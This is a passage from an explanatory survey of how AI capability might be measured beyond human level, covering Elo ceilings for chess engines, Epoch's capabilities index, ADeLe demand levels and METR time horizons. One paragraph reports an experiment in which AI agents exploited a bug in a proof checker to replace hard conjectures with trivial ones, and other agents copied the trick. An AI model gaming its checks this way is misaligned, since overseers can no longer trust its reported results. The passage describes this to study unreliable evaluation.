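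| Level | Opponent's computing steps in round n | Steps in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ω | n | 10 |
| ω × 2 | 2n | 20 |
| ω² | n² | 100 |
| ω^ω | n^n | 10 billion |

An agent reaches level ω² if it beats every opponent whose computing time eventually stays below n². We can learn more about the opponents from these levels than from Hibbard's original numbers, but any list of such levels ends somewhere, and all agents beyond the end again score infinity. Two more exotic number systems avoid this, but they depend on a mathematical object that provably exists but that nobody can write down.

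A short proof shows why ordinary numbers are not enough. Suppose they could rank all growth rates correctly, with no upper limit on the scores. Pick one growth rate that scores above 1, another above 2, another above 3, and so on. Adding more and more of these together as the game goes on produces a growth rate that eventually overtakes each of them. Its score would have to be higher than every whole number, and no ordinary number is.

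The proof covers all possible growth rates, including those that no computer program has. Programs can be put in a numbered list, and the items of any such list can be assigned ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 in the right order, although the sizes of the gaps between those numbers then have no meaning. The proof is therefore no reason to think that a bounded score must rank some programs wrongly.

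*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents without scores. It treats each environment as a voter in an election between two agents. This ranks the agents but can't show how far ahead the winner is.

### Superintelligence as a point on the scale

Nearly two decades after their original paper, Legg and Hutter co-wrote a Google DeepMind report that applies their measure to the future of AI. The report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at its end and places two milestones on it. The first is AGI, which is roughly as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The second is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which comes much further along.

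To count as an ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do so in virtually every field of human activity, so a system that is superhuman in only one, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, does not qualify. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and no system could qualify.

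Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system whose performance is virtually unchanged when a large group of people is added to it. This resembles the "efficient" rung on Yudkowsky's ladder. They reject this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, if people working with AI still improve its performance long after it has overtaken them.

They use the universal intelligence measure to guide their thinking and do not calculate scores for any system. They acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and that two systems with the same score can be good at very different things. One could count only tasks that people care about, but AIXI would then lose many of its guarantees. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI begins without any training, so the fair comparison is between AIXI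 and the method that produced the model, or between the model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

This definition of ASI is hard to turn into a test. If 20,000 experts each cost $100,000 a year, a human baseline for one problem would cost $20 billion. Genewein and colleagues accept that such benchmarks would be completely impractical. They add that people might not recognise an ASI if they gave it only everyday tasks.

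They therefore call for tests of general ability that do not saturate at human level and need little or no human input. They suggest letting AI systems write problems for each other, or measuring how well a system compresses data, which requires finding patterns in it. The data should not be text written by people, which they expect to stop distinguishing between systems once those systems are superhuman. *SuperARC*, a benchmark they cite, instead generates its tasks by algorithm at increasing levels of Kolmogorov complexity, much as the C-Test did. Another option is to set an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but results would be slow and noisy.

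Removing the ceiling does not make a test reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A score based on that checker would have kept rising without the agents getting any better at mathematics.

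Another of their candidates is competition between systems in zero-sum games, which is how people already compare chess programs.

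## Perfect play and the ratings of chess programs

The formula for chess ratings sets no maximum, so a player who keeps doing better than their rating predicts keeps gaining points. But the game limits how well anyone can play. In every position, at least one move leads to the best result the player can force, and nobody can do better than to choose such a move every time. This limit must eventually show up in the ratings.

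### Elo ratings and playing strength

Arpad Elo devised the system that most chess organisations use. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available game points. This rises to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Players who do better than predicted gain rating points. The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would not change them.

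The same predictions follow from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and compares strengths by ratio. A player three times as strong as another should take three points for every one the opponent takes, or 75%. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, an Elo rating is just the logarithm of this strength, adjusted by some arbitrary constants:

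strength = 10^(rating / 400)

An extra 400 rating points therefore multiplies a player's strength by 10, and an extra 120 doubles it.

### Felten's argument for a highest rating

In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten explained why ratings must have a ceiling. If Alice chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and makes 50 moves per game, she averages one error every two games, so at least half her games contain no errors.

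In those games she does as well as a perfect player would. If perfect play leads to a draw, she gets half a point each time. If it leads to a win for White, she wins with White and loses with Black, which also averages half a point per game. Even if she loses all her other games, she scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent. A score of 25% corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, which Felten rounds to 200. No player can therefore be rated more than about 200 points above Alice.

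The limit depends heavily on the error rate. The table assumes 50 moves per game and independent errors, which makes the gap for a 1% error rate slightly smaller than Felten's.

| Share of moves that are errors | Games without an error | Minimum score against a perfect player | Maximum rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 559 |
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |

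Any player, however weak, can be used to set an upper limit on the rating of perfect play. Someone who picks at random from 35 legal moves, 40 times in a row, has a chance of about 1 in 10^62 of playing a perfect game. Perfect play is therefore less than 25,000 rating points above random play. That limit is too high to be useful, and a useful estimate has to start from a player who is already close to perfect.

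Felten's argument also treats Alice's error rate as fixed, although a perfect opponent could steer the game towards positions she finds difficult. Peter Gerdes raised this objection in the comments on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. When several moves are equally good in theory, the player with the highest rating would choose the one most likely to provoke a mistake. Alice might then make far more errors than she does against ordinary opponents.

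The true error rate of a strong program is also unknown, because nobody knows the best move in most positions. Tables of perfect play cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, many of which no program would find without the tables. For positions with more pieces, researchers have to use one program to judge another's moves.

### Where the ceiling might be

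Felten took his figure for the highest rating, about 3600, from Regan. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan had supported it with a thought experiment about Viswanathan Anand, then the world champion, whose rating was 2791. Regan wrote that if Anand could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating could never rise above 3500. Two draws in a hundred games earn 1% of the points, and the formula above converts that score to a gap of 798 and a ceiling of about 3590. The official conversion table for chess ratings uses a slightly different curve and gives a gap of 677 and a ceiling of about 3470, which fits Regan's figure. At such lopsided scores, the choice of curve moves the ceiling by more than 100 points.

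By 2017 he was applying the same reasoning to programs. He assumed that the best ones, with a little randomness in their choice of moves, could score at least 10–15% against any opponent. Stockfish, a leading program, was then rated 3226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), so the ceiling would be between about 3530 and 3610.

Regan also estimates the rating of perfect play statistically. Stronger players make smaller errors on average, so he plots errors against ratings and extends the line to zero error. His seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), show how unreliable this is at the top of the scale. Depending on the data and the measure of error, the line reaches zero error at a rating anywhere from about 3200 to above 5000. The program that judges the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 in the mode he uses, and he warns that estimates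 above 3100 need other evidence.

He now suggests a range of 3500 to 4000, based on the idea that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any possible opponent. He considers this plausible but has not proved it. The definition covers opponents who set traps, so it meets Gerdes's objection, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit on chess ratings at around 4000. He argues that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always hold that draw. This explains why the best players would stop beating each other, but not why they would stop at a rating of 4000. The ceiling depends on how often imperfect players can hold a draw against a perfect one, which nobody has measured.

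### Straight line or exponential?

Felten put the historical growth of computer chess ratings at about 50 Elo points a year. He had used this linear growth to argue that exponential improvements in computers can produce much slower improvements in what AI achieves. Some readers objected that the same history is exponential when measured by strength. An extra 50 points a year multiplies strength by 1.33, so it doubles about every 2.4 years.

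Felten agreed that the two scales make identical predictions, and that any steadily rising measure can be redrawn in this way. He still considered Elo the natural measure for chess. Chess officials adopted it long before this debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's player classes each span 200 Elo points.

Another reader, Sami Liedes, replied that results only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Ord considers strength the more fundamental quantity and finds it unclear whether linear or exponential is the better description.

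Felten's evidence shows that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, which is a weak reason to treat equal Elo steps as equal steps in ability. Strength has the advantage of a definite meaning, because doubling it doubles a player's odds against any opponent. But neither scale measures how much better one player understands chess than another. Both scales have a ceiling, and a highest rating of 3600 corresponds to a highest strength of 10^9.

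### Did ratings level off?

In 2018 Felten estimated Stockfish's rating at about 3400 and that of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, at perhaps 3500. With a ceiling of 3600 and growth of 50 points a year, he expected ratings to flatten within a few years.

The ratings of chess programs kept rising. CCRL (2026), a volunteer-run rating list, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games and Houdini 6, from 2017, at 3520. The best program therefore gained 272 points over that period, although Stockfish ran on eight processors and Houdini on four. Much of the gain came from a new method that could not be predicted from Felten's straight line. Stockfish now judges positions with a neural network instead of handwritten rules, and Pohl (2025) found that this made Stockfish 16 about 295 points stronger.

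Regan's ceiling of 3600 was on a different scale from the rating of 3792, so that rating does not prove the ceiling was too low. He thought TCEC ratings were closer to the human scale than CCRL's, and in 2017 TCEC rated its champion, a version of Houdini, at 3192. His ceiling was therefore about 400 points above Houdini, which would be around 3930 on CCRL's list today. His assumption that the best programs of 2017 could score at least 10–15% against any opponent is also consistent with current ratings, since Houdini 6's deficit of 272 points implies that it would score about 17% against Stockfish 17.1.

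Recent growth has been slower than 50 points a year. In tests by Pohl (2026), Stockfish's rating rose from 3811 for version 16, released in June 2023, to 3905 for version 19 in September 2026, or about 30 points a year. But these games began from positions chosen to favour White, and the gains would look much smaller with ordinary openings.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Nearly everyone who studies chess believes that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, a player can win only if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Suppose two programs each make such a mistake on 0.1% of their moves. If each program plays 50 moves per game, about 90% of their games will contain no losing mistakes and end in a draw.

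On CCRL's list, stronger programs draw more often. A program rated 2603 drew 26% of its games, mostly against opponents of similar strength. The figure was 37% for one rated 3009, 59% for Houdini 6 at 3520, and 84% for one rated 3752.

Frequent draws keep ratings close together. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl reports 1,000 games from balanced openings between Stockfish 16 and another leading program, Torch 1. Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, a lead of 15 Elo points. Even if it had won all 84 decisive games, its lead would have been only 29 points.

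Testers therefore start games from positions where one side already has an advantage. Pohl collects the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players and has a program evaluate the resulting positions. He keeps those where White is ahead by about the value of a pawn. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. The better program may win with White and then hold a draw with Black.

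With one set of unbalanced openings, Stockfish 16 beat Torch 1 by 335 wins to 96, with 569 draws, and its lead grew to 85 Elo points, from 15 with ordinary openings. Extra computing power also appears to raise ratings more when the openings are unbalanced. Pohl's *Anti Draw Openings* describes an experiment in which doubling the processor threads raised Stockfish 13's rating by 20 points with ordinary openings and by 64 with unbalanced ones.

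The advantage must not be too large, or both programs will win with White and the pair of games won't show which is stronger. Pohl recommends a draw rate of 45% to 60%. The upper leagues of TCEC also use biased openings, according to a contributor to the forum discussion *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (2024).

These tests arguably exaggerate differences that hardly matter in normal chess, because top programs would rarely reach such positions by themselves. This is not a serious problem for ranking programs, but it affects claims about the speed of progress. Three sources give very different gains from Stockfish 17 to Stockfish 18. The announcement of Stockfish 18 gives "up to 46 points", Pohl's ratings differ by 29, and a hobby tester's list, SCCT (2026), has a difference of 3 with a margin of error of 5. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the program Komodo, wrote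 in *The trouble with UHO* (2022) that with ordinary openings, long thinking times and powerful computers, the difference between top programs will always be roughly zero.

Felten's forecast therefore looks much better for ordinary openings than for unbalanced ones. But a plateau in ordinary games does not mean that the programs play perfectly. Two perfect players who played the same opening twice, swapping colours, would always split the points equally, because each would get the best possible result with each colour. Stockfish 16 scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19 in Pohl's tests, so it must make mistakes in the positions tested.

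### Ratings from different pools

A rating describes a player's results within a pool of opponents linked by games, either directly or through other players. Someone has to choose the starting level for each pool. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings from there. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human rating exists for programs this strong.

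The same program can therefore have very different ratings. Stockfish 18 is at 3875 on Pohl's list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 4093 for Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces, and 3829 for Chess324, a variant that leaves the kings and rooks in place.

Subtracting a constant would not make the lists comparable, because the choice of openings also widens or narrows the gaps between ratings. Kaufman warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that a new top program would get a much higher rating if it played a larger share of its games from unbalanced openings than its rivals did. Growth rates are comparable only if testers keep the conditions the same.

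### How far above people?

RamaChess' *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest ever reached by a human, as 2882. It compares this with a rating of "4000+" for Stockfish 18 and concludes that the program is over 1,200 points stronger. That subtraction mixes two rating pools, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish's comes from games against other programs.

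If Regan's range for the ceiling is right on the human scale, the headroom above Carlsen is somewhere between about 600 and 1,100 points.

| Assumed highest rating | Lead over Carlsen's peak | Strength relative to Carlsen | Carlsen's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3500 | 618 | 35 times | 2.8% |
| 3600 | 718 | 62 times | 1.6% |
| 4000 | 1,118 | 624 times | 0.16% |

By a rough estimate, programs have already covered about four-fifths of this range if the ceiling is 3600, and about half if it is 4000. The estimate takes Houdini's TCEC rating of 3192 and adds the 272 points that separate it from Stockfish 17.1 on CCRL's list, which gives about 3460, or 580 points above Carlsen's peak. This assumes that TCEC ratings match the human scale and that the gap between the two programs would be the same on both lists, so the 3460 figure could easily be wrong by 100 points or more.

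Games against people would be a poor way to improve the estimate of a perfect player's rating. A program rated 3460 should take 97% of the points from Carlsen at his peak, and a perfect player rated 3600 should take 98%. Telling the two apart would require a very long match against him, but if they played each other, the program should lose clearly, with only 31% of the points.

Other games may leave much more room above human level than chess does. Regan notes in *Truth From Zero?* that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, had a rating of 5185 on the scale used for Go, more than 1,500 points above the best human players. A lead of 1,500 points means about 5,600 times the strength. He attributes the difference from chess to draws, which let a much weaker chess player save half a point. He also gives a lead of more than 1,500 points for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But this compares a program's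 rating of nearly 4500 in DeepMind's paper with a human rating of 2703 from a separate list, so it may have the same problem as the comparison between Stockfish and Carlsen.

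## Scales without a fixed top: estimated ability and task length

An Elo rating comes from games between two players, but the same arithmetic works when one side is a test and the system wins by getting most of the questions right. Given results from enough tests, researchers can put systems and tests on a single scale with no maximum, and add harder tests when the old ones become saturated. They can also rate tasks directly, by the abilities they require or by how long people take to complete them. A system can score above human level on any of these scales, but researchers have often extrapolated such scores rather than measured them.

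### One curve for many tests

The usual model gives each system an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On this S-shaped curve, a system whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a system 1 unit below the test scores 27%, and one 2 units above it scores 88%. With a slope of 2, the same two systems score 12% and 98%. Tests with a narrow range of question difficulty have steeper slopes, so systems go quickly from failing them to saturating them.

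The invented table shows five systems and two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| System | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| B | 4 | 98% | 27% |
| C | 6 | 99.8% | 73% |
| D | 12 | over 99.999% | 99.9% |
| E | 20 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |

Suppose A has taken only the easy test, C has taken only the hard one, and both scored 73%. B has taken both tests, and its scores put it 4 units above the easy one and 1 unit below the hard one. The tests must therefore be 5 units apart, and since A and C got the same score, C must be 5 units above A. Researchers can compare systems that never took the same test in this way, as long as other systems link the tests.

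D and E show where this stops working. If the hard test has 500 questions of similar difficulty, D has a 63% chance of getting them all right, and E is almost certain to. To estimate ability from a score, researchers use the formula in reverse:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

For a score of 100%, this means dividing by zero. An ability of 12 fits a perfect result well, 20 fits it better, and a million better still. The result rules out low values, since a system with an ability of 10 would get all 500 questions right less than 4% of the time. Perfect scores on every available test therefore set a lower limit on ability but no upper limit.

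Errors in the answer key cause the opposite problem. If they limit a perfect system to a score of 94%, the formula with a slope of 1 places its ability only 2.75 units above the test's difficulty, however able it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once. They left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to one another.

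The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If the statistical model is right, this is an interval scale, so the difference of 1.05 units between them is meaningful.

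Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For convenience, it is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch AI states that it has no maximum. One version of GPT-5 mini, at 142 in Epoch AI's data, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, so its ability lies between the difficulty levels of the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Hong.

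The estimates are less certain at the top. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI gives a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends 4.4 points above the estimate but only 2.5 below it, as one would expect when few tests are hard enough to rule out a higher ability. For its separate indices in areas such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. The general index requires results on at least four benchmarks, but they can all be close to 100%. A system with perfect scores might still get a finite number, because the fitting method of Ho and colleagues penalises extreme values, but the strength of that penalty would largely determine the result.

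The difficulty of the hardest tests is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated it, because most models scored close to zero on those tests, where the curve is nearly flat. Later results can correct such an error, but doing so also shifts the estimates for other models and tests. Epoch AI warns that a model's index may change slightly even without new tests of that model.

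Reducing ability to one number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The estimate also depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

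### Human experts on the same scale

An index of 154 doesn't show whether a model is better than people. To find out, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added human results to the data used by Ho and colleagues and treated each group of people as another AI model.

| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
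| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

GPT-5 has an ability of 2.81 here and 2.65 in the original paper, which shows how much a value can move between fits.

To get this ranking, the lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The scale rates a test as harder the worse AI systems do on it, and they had done badly on common-sense tests. Researchers had mostly given those tests to ordinary people, who did well, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question, but the fit included no data on experts doing so. An AI system may solve the chemistry problem but fail the common-sense question. The lab concludes that people and AI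 systems fit on a single scale only approximately.

Most of the human groups have only two to four results each. In the lab's list, the committee of experts has two. The first is from FrontierMath, where teams totalling about 40 people solved 35% of the problems between them in four and a half hours. The second is how often experts agreed with each other on a finance test, which isn't really a score.

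The level for top performers is also based on two results of 90%, one from the best GeoBench player and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist took questions of every level from MATH, a mathematics test, but the lab entered the score for the hardest level only.

The evidence that AI has passed domain experts is better, because both have taken the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists scored about 70% in one study and 81% in another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 85% to 88%. This superhuman result was measured directly, but only on short questions with known answers. By contrast, a reading above 4.53 would be mostly extrapolation, because the human level depends on two scores and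 the shape of the curve.

### Rating the tasks instead of the systems

The ADeLe Team criticises Epoch AI's index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and both change every few months. The team instead decides how demanding each task is before looking at any AI system's results.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A language model uses written descriptions of each level to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 to 5 or higher. For spatial reasoning, level 0 includes copying text without regard to its layout, level 3 includes imagining the path of a ball thrown in a light wind, and level 5 includes writing instructions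 for assembling a complicated machine. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

Researchers then fit an S-shaped curve for each ability, using questions on which no other ability is rated higher. A system's score is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Since the demand levels are fixed in advance, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

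The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models with tasks it had not used to fit the predictions. When a question that GPT-4o answered correctly is paired with one it got wrong, the predictions give the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 85% of the time. The figure is 73% for the least predictable model, and guessing would give 50%.

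Zhou and colleagues describe the demand levels as robust to saturation. This is true of the ratings, because a level-5 question stays at level 5 even if every system can answer it. But a lack of hard questions can still limit estimates of ability. No question in the first version is rated above 5, and the best models already score higher than that. Their scores are extrapolated from how reliably they answer questions below their limit, like the abilities of D and E in the invented table.

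An ADeLe score also doesn't show how a system compares with people. Level 5 in a field of knowledge corresponds to graduate education, but ADeLe doesn't specify a matching group for a score of 6 or 7.

### Levels based on the world population

Romero and colleagues propose to give the levels such a meaning. A question's level would depend on the share of the world's population that could answer it:

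level = −log(share who succeed) / log(B)

The base, B, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in 10 can answer a level-1 question, one in 100 a level-2 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. ADeLe originally assumed a base of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues estimated the base for each ability and found large differences.

The table shows what some of their estimates would imply in a world of 8 billion people.

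| Ability | Base | People who could answer a level-5 question | Level that one person could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 240 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,600 | 8.0 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 80,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 590,000 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.3 million | 14.0 |

No one alive would therefore score 10 for attention, but hundreds of people could for knowledge. For comprehension, Romero and colleagues put the base at about 1, which means people did about as well on the questions rated hardest as on the easy ones. This makes the existing comprehension levels almost useless for judging how rare that ability is.

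Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers used language models to estimate how people worldwide would do on questions from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. They gave a model each question, a description of the people who took it and the share who got it right, then asked what share of the world population would succeed. To check the method, they had models predict the overall results of a test from those of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests and 12 to 16 on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science.

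The language models may have made the TIMSS estimates worse. Their predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. Romero and colleagues regard this as a limitation that better models and calibration could overcome.

Even the smaller error is a problem at the top of the scale. An error of 3 percentage points matters little if half of all people can answer a question, but with a base of 10, levels 2 and 3 correspond to 1% and 0.1% of people. School tests are not designed to detect abilities that one person in 100,000 has, so the figures for high levels come mostly from extending a line. For understanding other people's minds, the line slopes the wrong way, as if more demanding questions were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a lack of difficult examples.

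It is unclear what a level means once nobody can reach it. With a base of 10, level 12 stands for one person in a trillion, which is about 125 times the current world population, so no survey could confirm it. Romero and colleagues compare their approach to defining a unit of length by the average human foot and then using it to measure other objects. The unit can measure a wall 100 feet long, even though no human foot is that long.

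The comparison works for length because people can lay one foot-long ruler after another along the wall. Two level-5 abilities cannot be combined this way into one of level 10. Researchers could write a description of level 12, as ADeLe does for the lower levels, but it would no longer be tied to the population. They could also show that a system solves problems that no person has solved, which is evidence that it is above the human range, but how far above would still be an extrapolation.

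### METR's time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. A system with a four-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people four hours in only ten minutes.

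Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each according to METR (2026), and every attempt either passes or fails. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (human time / horizon)^slope)

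This is the same model as before, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of four hours, a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which would be one hour in this example. With a slope of 2 it would be two hours, so systems with the same 50% horizon can differ in reliability.

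In METR's original study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. By the spring of 2026 the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* noted that this was close to the most METR could measure. According to METR, only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026 took people eight hours or more. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

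In June 2026, METR tried to find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of the hardest software tasks. METR could not find one, although the model failed some tasks and sometimes misread complicated instructions. METR said it would need more hard tasks.

An invented example shows why a long horizon is so uncertain. Suppose an evaluator has 31 tasks that each take people 16 hours, and four of the tasks have faulty checks that no solution can pass. A perfect system completes the other 27. With a slope of 1, its estimated horizon is 16 × 27 / 4, or 108 hours. The same system would have an estimated horizon of 480 hours if only one task were faulty, and no finite estimate if none were.

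In November 2026, METR released an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that depend more on judgment. The models did much worse on the tasks that depend more on judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence of a long horizon in other work.

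### Tasks that people cannot complete

METR's scale has no maximum, but it measures tasks by the time people need to complete them, so a task that nobody can complete has no human time. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved a problem that Erdős had posed in 1931 and that no person had solved. Counting the years since then would give a human time of almost a century, but nobody worked on the problem for all of that time. The problem therefore has no place on the scale, although its solution is some of the best evidence that the system can do what people had not done.

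Missing human times are already a problem on ordinary tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. For tasks where no one succeeded, METR estimated the time with a rule of thumb. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

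Leaving out failures also hides where human level is. Suppose only a third of experts who try a type of eight-hour task complete it. A system that completes half of these tasks has a horizon of eight hours and is more reliable than the experts. If nearly all experts could complete them, a system with the same horizon would be less reliable than the experts. No number of hours therefore marks the start of superhuman performance, and evaluators would also have to compare success rates.

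The human reference can also shift as people get better tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR allowed people to use language models on some of its tasks. People with AI assistance finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter and the AI system's horizon falls. The WeirdML analysis instead used a typical AI researcher working without AI as its reference. But language models estimated all the human times, and nobody timed any researchers to check the estimates.

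Because long tasks are lacking, some commentators convert Epoch AI's index into a time horizon. When the index started, 5 extra points corresponded to roughly twice the horizon. Ho and colleagues also found a close relationship, with ability on their scale explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, but applying it to much stronger models assumes that the relationship holds beyond the tasks METR has timed.

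*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may arise because real research is messier than benchmark tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the conversion would be that far off on tasks like METR's. But it does show that a converted horizon is a poor guide to how long a piece of work one can hand to a system.

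### How much depends on the curve

Researchers choose the S-shaped curve, and the choice affects the size of the gaps between systems. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% adds 2 units of ability, and going from 88% to 98% adds almost 2 more. With a straight line that is equally steep in the middle and stops at 0% and 100%, the first improvement is worth 1.5 units and the second only 0.4. For the same scores, the second improvement is almost as large as the first on one scale and about a quarter as large on the other.

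Ho and colleagues tried such a line and found that it predicted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve did. They also repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random. The best models gained between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of these repetitions, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. ErnestScribbler got similar results with METR's data, where the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

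These checks are good evidence against the worry that the broad trend comes from one arbitrary choice. They work because most systems have taken some tests on which they scored neither very high nor very low, and the two curves nearly agree in that range. The checks are much less reassuring for a system that scores close to 100% on everything, because that is where the curves disagree most and the data are least informative.

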